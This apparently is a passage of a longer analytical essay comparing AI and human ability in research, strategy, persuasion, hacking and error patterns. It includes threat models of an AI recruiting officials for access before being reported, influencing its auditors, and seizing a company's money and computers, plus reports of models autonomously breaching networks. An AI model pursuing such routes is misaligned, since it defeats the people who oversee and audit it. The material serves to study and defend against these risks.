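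Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in the October round averaged 65 per cent on 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

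A model can meet an average of 82 per cent of the requirements and still fail every task. Suppose each task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82 per cent of the time. It meets all ten only 14 per cent of the time, and has about a one in five chance of failing all 11 tasks. So Epoch's result doesn't show that the models are useless, and a modest improvement could turn many failures into passes. If the model met 95 per cent of the requirements, it would pass about 60 per cent of the tasks.

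All three results can be true because the tests give models different amounts of help. In *TasteVal*, somebody had already chosen the problem, and the model saw a score after each experiment, while *TASTE* and Epoch's tests gave no score to work towards. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four *TasteVal* problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts always had a score. The explanation also fits Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result.

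The experts in *TasteVal* were better at interpreting results. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A planner who can't tell luck from progress may do well in a test with little noise but badly in a business, where results are very noisy.

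New ideas don't explain the gap between the experts and the models. Jaffe and Sherburn found no entirely new ideas in 540 of the models' final entries, and the experts' entries contained none either. Most entries from the experts and the better models combined known methods, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for either to do more.

### Does a person make the AI's plan better?

Chess teams were the first good evidence that people and machines could plan better together. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could use a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs who were skilled at judging when to trust each program used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters.

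That skill became less valuable once the best program was stronger than any person in almost every kind of position. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly every top game now ends in a draw. This may be because people can no longer improve on the programs' moves, or because the programs play so close to perfectly that nobody could.

A little algebra shows why it gets harder to help a good adviser. Suppose an AI is right a share a of the time. A person who reviews its answers corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Together they are right

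a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

of the time, so the person helps only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, the person has to be 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer and put it right as to spoil a right one. At 90 per cent it is 9 times, and at 99 per cent it is 99 times.

Experiments with older AI show the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. It also tended to do worse on decisions, and better on creating things such as text. Nearly all of the AI in these experiments is now obsolete, but people still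 make results worse if they overrule an AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Later trials found different gaps between the performance of AI alone and that of people using it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary references, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found a much larger gap. Given a description of a patient, the models alone named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, but members of the public who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally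 would. People left out important details when they described the symptoms to the models, and often didn't act on good suggestions.

There is less evidence on strategy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites two 2026 studies of people using AI tools. In an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate. In a study by Camuffo and colleagues, the tool's design affected whether people evaluated its advice critically or just followed it.

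The venture tournament also tested a simple team. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the true result, which was worse than Gemini's 0.74 alone. If the AI's ranking has correlation a with the truth, the person's has correlation h and the two have correlation r with each other, then their average has correlation

(a + h) / √(2 + 2r)

With a at 0.74, h at 0.45 and r at 0.58 (the highest correlation the paper reports between an investor and a top model), the team scores 0.67. If r had been 0.2, the lowest the paper reports, the team would have scored 0.77 with an equally accurate investor. How much a person adds therefore depends on whether they know something the AI doesn't, as well as on how accurate they are. Everybody in the tournament read the same summary. A manager who has met the founders, or who knows that a supplier is about to fail,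 could add far more.

The investor and the model also didn't talk to each other, so the result is weak evidence about how a team would do if its members could question each other's reasons. *TasteVal* suggests that in research, the AI on such a team could propose and interpret experiments at a thirtieth of the cost, while an expert checked whether an improvement was larger than the noise. Nobody has reported a test of that team, because the experts in that study had to design their experiments without AI.

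These results are discouraging for people who hope to match an AI by working with AI of their own. People who often overrule their tools may lose some of the benefit, while those who always follow them do exactly as well as the tools, which makes it a contest between two AIs. Losing some accuracy may still be worthwhile if a person who overrules a few good plans also stops one that serves a wrong aim. None of these trials measured that benefit.

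### Checking a plan you couldn't have made

People don't have to be able to make a plan themselves if they can tell whether it is good. This can work well in mathematics, where a program called a proof checker tests whether each line of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because the checker only applies those rules, it works even if the proof is thousands of lines long and contains ideas that no person has had. People only have to confirm that the statement being proved, which is usually much shorter than the proof, says what they meant.

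Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI in this way to produce far more software with a proof of security. The proof would be just as good if it came from an untrusted AI. But it would cover only the properties that people had thought to specify, so it wouldn't stop somebody from giving away their password.

Strategies rarely come with anything like this; the AI chief executive's plan, for example, has no short explanation. Exposing a bad plan is easier than confirming a good one. Suppose a rival can respond in ten ways at each of six stages. Showing that a plan survives every response means examining a million (10⁶) sequences, but one sequence that defeats the plan is enough to show that it fails, and a person could follow its six responses step by step. So people could ask several AI systems to look for such a sequence, and check any that the systems found.

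A business plan is harder to check than a chess move because no rules settle what happens next. If a critic predicts how customers will behave, the planner can disagree, and nobody can settle the argument without trying the plan. Otherwise people have to rely on somebody's judgement, and judging plans is the kind of work today's AI does worst. Models have trouble choosing between research proposals, and in Epoch's tests they preferred their own work to better work by people. A company that asked a model to choose between the model's own plan and a manager's could easily get the wrong answer.

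The remaining option is to judge the planner by its results, which can take a very long time. Suppose an AI's strategies make companies grow by an average of 12 per cent a year instead of 10, but luck moves each year's growth up or down by about 20 percentage points. After n years, the uncertainty in a company's average growth is about 20/√n points. It takes 400 years for that uncertainty to fall to 1 point, which is small enough to detect a 2-point advantage clearly.

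If the AI advised 400 similar companies whose luck was independent, one year would be enough to judge its planning. An AI developer with many customers might find out how good its planner is long before any single customer could. But a recession hits most companies at once, so even the developer would need more than a year. The method can't help a government decide whether to trust an AI's plan for a war, because there is no large set of similar wars to compare.

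## Contests of persuasion and hacking between AI and people

A war plan also has to work against an enemy trying to make it fail. Forecasting contests and research tests have no such opponent. Outside games, researchers have tested AI against people or their defences mainly in persuasion and hacking.

### Can people be talked into anything?

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation. They argue that anybody who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. Elkus, in The New Atlantis, adds the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health agencies, universities and charities failed to get the public to wear masks, despite having far more combined knowledge and computing power than any individual.

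Both examples are less reassuring than they look. Parents seldom win the argument about the toy, but they usually get the toy by offering a biscuit or waiting until the child is asleep. The mask campaign needed many millions of people to cooperate, but a bank robber may need help from only one employee.

Elkus also reports Toby Ord's opposing view. Hackers and scammers have already used the internet to break into important systems, steal huge sums, and bribe and blackmail people. Many of their victims were presumably at least as clever as they were. A machine might therefore manipulate people without superhuman insight, just by approaching enough of them.

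Approaching many people works only if those who refuse keep quiet. Suppose an AI writes to officials one at a time and asks for access to a secure building. Each official agrees with probability c, reports the approach with probability r and otherwise ignores it. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is

c / (c + r)

If an AI approached officials one by one, and one in 1,000 would agree to help while one in 100 would report it, its chance of finding a helper before being reported would be about 9 per cent. An AI twice as persuasive would have only a 17 per cent chance. But if only one official in 1,000 would report it, even the less persuasive AI would have a 50 per cent chance. Telephone fraudsters do well partly because a report from one victim rarely stops them from ringing the next.

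### AI against paid persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. It reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

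Among the human persuaders, the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. In every group except the ordinary online workers, the best persuaders could win up to £1,000, which gave participants a strong reason to try hard.

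| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the topics, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

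No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

The AI won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95 per cent confidence interval, −1.7 to 1.6 points). It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

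This partly supports Barak and Edelman. At human speed, the AI persuaded people no better than a good debater could, so there is no sign that it had found a method of persuasion unavailable to humans. But an AI that wanted to get its way wouldn't limit itself to human speed. Developers have also released stronger models since the trials.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI trying to swing a vote would do best to talk to people shortly beforehand or to keep talking to them, though it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

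Two large trials from 2025 measured AI's persuasive effect but did not compare it with that of human experts. One in *Science*, also led by Hackenburg, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The other, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tried to change people's preferences before real elections. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

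### Opinions, donations and self-interest

People don't have to give anything up to change an answer on a questionnaire, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on what they gave.

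The experiment shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't against most people's interests, and many donors were probably glad to have done it.

An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, comes closer. People earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. An older Claude model succeeded more often than humans who were paid to persuade, even when it argued for wrong answers. People who followed its wrong advice earned less, but they did so because they believed something false, not because they knowingly gave up something they wanted. The sums were small, and the human persuaders weren't professionals.

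No high-stakes trial has tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and ethics committees are unlikely to approve one in which an AI persuades people to give up their savings.

The participants in these trials also lacked some ordinary protections. They had agreed to talk to a stranger, and they gave their answers straight after the conversation. A person who gets an odd request at work can ask a colleague or take time before responding. Such checks matter because people were bad at sensing when claims were inaccurate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up.

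### A hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the strongest hacking result so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that the institute, a government research body, has built. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it contained no weak path for the AI to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

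| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No person helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its networks before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's chief executive wrote in December, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

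The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three more important qualifications: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The safeguards matter a great deal for what a member of the public could do with the model, but much less for the model's capabilities. The effect of the head start is harder to judge, but GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and failed every time, so the head start can't have made the test easy.

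The biggest gap is the lack of a security team, which might have noticed the intruder within the 15 hours and disconnected the machines it was using. Evidence from human intruders suggests that such teams offer real but unreliable protection. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from the American government's cybersecurity agency got deep into the networks of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial break-in.

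Skilled people can therefore also break into well-protected organisations, and the biggest change is the price. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. A human team that needed a month for each network would take 83 years.

The models have limits on real systems. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra the task of finding unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "elite" category. (GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so what people find difficult is only a rough guide to what will stop an AI.)

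Criminals mostly don't need such skill. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently against organisations that had neglected basic security. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In most of these cases, the models also used basic methods.

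### Why attack and defence may not gain equally

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before an intruder does. The AI Security Institute tried this on a test version of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff and a range of leading models found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Whether AI makes a network safer depends on how many flaws people actually repair. Suppose a network has n flaws, any of which would let an intruder in. Defenders repair each flaw in time with probability d, and the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability a. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets in with probability

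1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

| Network with 100 flaws | Attacker finds | Defenders repair | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5% | 50% | 92% |
| AI helps both sides | 50% | 95% | 92% |
| AI helps defenders more | 50% | 99% | 39% |
| Defenders find flaws but don't repair more of them | 50% | 50% | Almost certain |

In these illustrative numbers, an attacker who finds ten times as many flaws gains nothing if defenders leave a tenth as many unrepaired. If defenders could repair every flaw, the attacker's skill wouldn't matter. But the final row fairly describes an organisation that gets a long list of repairs every month and installs half of them.

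*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had repaired more than a thousand in a month.

Installing repairs is slow partly because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gives this as one reason he expects attackers to gain more from AI, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on live systems, where a new firewall rule might stop a company from taking orders. So a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon points out that a company's directors can hold their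 own staff to account, but not an attacker.

Chismon's other reason is that attackers can clearly tell whether they have succeeded. An AI can try something, see whether it got in, and try again. Defenders often lack such a clear signal, since a quiet week may mean that the network is safe or that nobody has noticed the intruder. AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable results, which include much of an attacker's work. The main defensive task with checkable results is finding and repairing flaws in code.

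If Chismon is right, Barak and Edelman's bank could have tools as good as the intruder's and still lose, because it can't let them act as quickly. The bank could give its tools more freedom where mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, it might let an AI isolate one employee's laptop at night, but require a person's approval to disconnect the payment system. Chismon thinks that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe, and that organisations shouldn't wait for it.

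### From a network to a society

If an AI takes over a company's network, the staff can still unplug the machines and restore their records from copies. Banks can freeze accounts, police can arrest accomplices, and rivals have good reason to help expose the intruder. Barak and Edelman point out that people have traditionally dealt with bad actors by deterrence as well as prevention. The threat of prison might deter the people whose help the AI needs, even though it wouldn't deter the AI itself.

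However, persuasion and hacking make each other easier. An intruder can persuade somebody to hand over a network password, then read the staff's emails to learn whom they trust and how they write. A test of either skill alone could therefore underestimate what an AI could do with both. The AI might also need to persuade only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with a wrong aim could influence its auditors. The trials found that AI had an advantage in a situation much like that of auditors reading its long written reports. Auditors could reduce that advantage by limiting the length of the reports and having somebody else check the claims.

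Rival AIs could help too, depending on who controls them. Hackenburg and colleagues think that if both sides of an argument use equally persuasive models, power could pass to the companies that build the models, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

No trial so far has combined these. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for hacking tests with active defenders, which would be a first step. RAND also saw one model use another model's progress in breaking into a system, so defenders would have to show that they can remove an intruder completely.

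A more complete test would last for months. An AI would try to gain control of the money and computers in an isolated copy of a real company, whose staff had agreed to take part. The staff would have AI tools as good as the attacker's, and they could consult lawyers, call in outside experts and disconnect anything they liked. A team of expert human intruders would attempt the same task against another group of staff, and the researchers would repeat the exercise enough times to rule out luck.

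The most informative result would be what the AI still controlled a month after the staff discovered it. If they removed it every time, as quickly as they removed the human intruders, superhuman skill at breaking in would look much less like an ability to outsmart a society. If it kept control even though they knew it was there and were free to switch systems off, people could no longer count on laws and off switches to make up for being outsmarted. It would be more worrying still if nobody discovered the AI, especially since the staff would know from the first day that an attack was coming.

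## Whether mistakes become rarer, stranger or more alike as AI improves

An intruder has to break into a network only once, so most failed attempts don't matter in a hacking test, but people who let an AI run a hospital or a power grid have to care about every failure. AI already makes fewer errors than people in some kinds of work, such as driving taxis. But the errors that remain could be harder to foresee, or more likely to happen in many places at once.

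### Fewer wrong answers, but plenty of guesses

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models hallucinate, using 6,000 hard questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. One question is how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, in millions of British thermal units. The right answer is 24.8, and an answer of 25 counts as partially correct and 28 as wrong. A model can also decline to answer, perhaps by replying that it would have to check a table. The models can't search the internet, and the researchers tell them that it is better to decline than to be wrong.

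Artificial Analysis, the testing company where Jackson and colleagues work, calculates

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

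A model with a rate of 59 per cent can still answer most questions correctly. If it answers 75 out of 100 correctly, it gets about 15 wrong and declines or half-answers the other 10.

Wrong answers have become much rarer. The test's net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The table gives the best results in the original paper and on three Artificial Analysis pages: *AA-Omniscience* in April 2026, the September version of that page, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December.

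| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% | 4.8 |
| April 2026 | 57% | 33 |
| September 2026 | 67% | 44 |
| December 2026 | 79% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October, so the last row understates the improvement.

The model with the best net score in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36 per cent of the questions right. Its net score of 4.8 implies that it got about 31 per cent wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the December leader, got 79 per cent right and about 12 per cent wrong. But among the questions each model failed to get right, Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer to about 49 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 to about 57 per cent. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes because it can answer more of the questions. These figures don't show that it is better at recognising when it can't answer correctly,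 although the questions it still fails are presumably harder.

Other models have become better at admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score of any model in October while rarely guessing, so a model can know a lot and still admit when it doesn't know something.

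Rates from different tests are hard to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent a few hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 51 per cent for the same model. A rate can be low because a model seldom guesses, or because the test mostly covers things the model knows. But both sources agree that GPT-6 Astra hallucinates much less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

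### When a guess is worth making

Jackson and colleagues put part of the blame on the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for declining, so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. A guess with probability q of being right then earns an average of

q − k(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, a model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong dose of a drug does 19 times as much harm as the right dose does good, an AI should prescribe only when it is more than 95 per cent sure.

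To follow this rule, an AI needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. An AI is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent sure, and likewise at other levels of confidence. AI forecasters must be fairly well calibrated to match professionals on events a few months away, because overconfidence lowers their scores.

The hallucination rate is only a rough guide to calibration. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, answers them all and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100 per cent, because it declined none of the 40 questions it got wrong. A model that declines everything has a rate of zero. In September a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1 per cent. Jackson and colleagues found that models with higher general intelligence didn't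 reliably hallucinate less.

A superintelligence that didn't recognise the limits of its knowledge would have no reason to run an extra test or ask for help. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb similarly didn't recognise the limits of their knowledge about lithium-7.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Some mistakes stay hidden because nobody has tried what triggers them. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained a second program solely to defeat it. In its most successful attack, the second program lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the second program's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring.

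Longer searches didn't reliably protect KataGo. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack could succeed even when the program's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. The research team's Go expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers' attacker, after further training, won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from the new attack, the next attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used a large search for each move. Another attacker used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two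 stones. The extra training made the attacks harder and may have reduced their variety, but it didn't remove the weakness.

KataGo might have played millions of games against ordinary opponents without anyone noticing the flaw, since few of them would have tried to build that position. Similarly, a long safety record shows how a system copes with the situations that usually arise, but is little evidence of how it would cope with one that somebody has designed to make it fail.

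The result is mildly encouraging for people who worry about being outsmarted, because it means a player can be far better than us and still have a weakness we can exploit. But the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its defeats. People in a real conflict with a superintelligence probably wouldn't get that much practice. Its developers could practise on a copy beforehand, which is a good reason to pay people to attack a system before anyone relies on it.

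### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

The ring attack works repeatedly against KataGo, but other AI errors disappear when someone asks the question again. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that cleverer systems would mostly make erratic errors like these. He proposed, in what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour tends to serve one consistent set of goals. He observed that people, the cleverest animals, constantly sabotage their own plans.

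To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists he knew to help with a survey. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for incoherence, in which case a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone just because it does more.

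Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, who now works at Anthropic, is one of the co-authors. Their method splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams. One AI always prescribes 12, and another prescribes 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Bias is the distance between an AI's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. An AI's mean squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. The first AI has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 2² + 0 = 4. The second has no bias, because its average dose is 10, but its variance is 4, so its error is also 4.

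Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

The first AI overdoses every patient in every hospital that uses a copy of it, but a single test could reveal the fault. The second AI's errors are scattered, so they are unlikely to affect every hospital on the same day. But it might pass a test by chance, and its errors could go unnoticed for a long time because the hospital's total use of the drug would look normal.

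The second AI is easier to improve without knowing what is wrong. If it produces 16 answers and the hospital uses their average, the variance falls from 4 to 4/16 = 0.25. Averaging does nothing for the first AI. When Hägele and colleagues combined answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works only before anyone acts, because a dose can't be averaged with others once a patient has taken it.

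### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software and answering questions about AI safety. They usually gave each model the same task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

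Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Hard questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. They therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more erratic.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both consistent and erratic. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a simplified task that trained models to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure, consistent error (bias) fell faster with model size than erratic error (variance).

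Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

That example drew attention partly because a critic, RobertM, quoted it. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that incoherence measures what kind of errors a system makes, not how many. An AI whose doses vary at random between 9.99 and 10.01 milligrams has an incoherence of 1 but is an excellent prescriber. In the same way, a superintelligence could count as very incoherent and still be competent enough to take over the world. Sohl-Dickstein replied that erratic errors would still be preferable, because any goal the system wasn't trained to pursue would be unlikely to stay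 the same across copies or over time. But in the discussion under RobertM's essay, a co-author of the study conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured, and Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post.

RobertM also argues that incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a clear increase. But one of those is the survey of his acquaintances and the other is the simplified mathematical task, so his count overstates the evidence from real language models.

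The finding about length has survived criticism better, but it may have other explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, in which case the extra scatter would come from the questions and not the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that errors with different causes and remedies can all look like variance.

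Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers, so the models' training objectives were unlikely to conflict with what people wanted. This is the most important limitation for the question of wrong aims. If developers reward the wrong thing, as with the hospital AI that kept its waiting list short, a more capable model should pursue the wrong thing more consistently. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink.

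An agent can also be dangerous without being coherent. A reader who commented on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum copy of the 2023 essay, objected that it seems to assume an agent can be harmed only by a more coherent one. Humans have harmed gorillas without being more coherent than they are. The essay already allows for this possibility. In it, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability that serves a consistent goal. If ability grows tenfold while that share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

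### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies made unrelated errors, people could catch most mistakes by asking two models and looking for disagreement. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options and one correct answer, and each model gets 100 wrong. The table compares unrelated errors with errors that largely overlap.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
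|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Only one right | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | About 3 | 44 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A person who trusts an answer only when the models agree cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent if the models' errors are unrelated, but only to 4.9 per cent if the errors overlap.

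Two separate quantities matter here. The first is how often both models fail on the same question. If each has an error rate e and both are wrong with probability b, the correlation between their failures is

(b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

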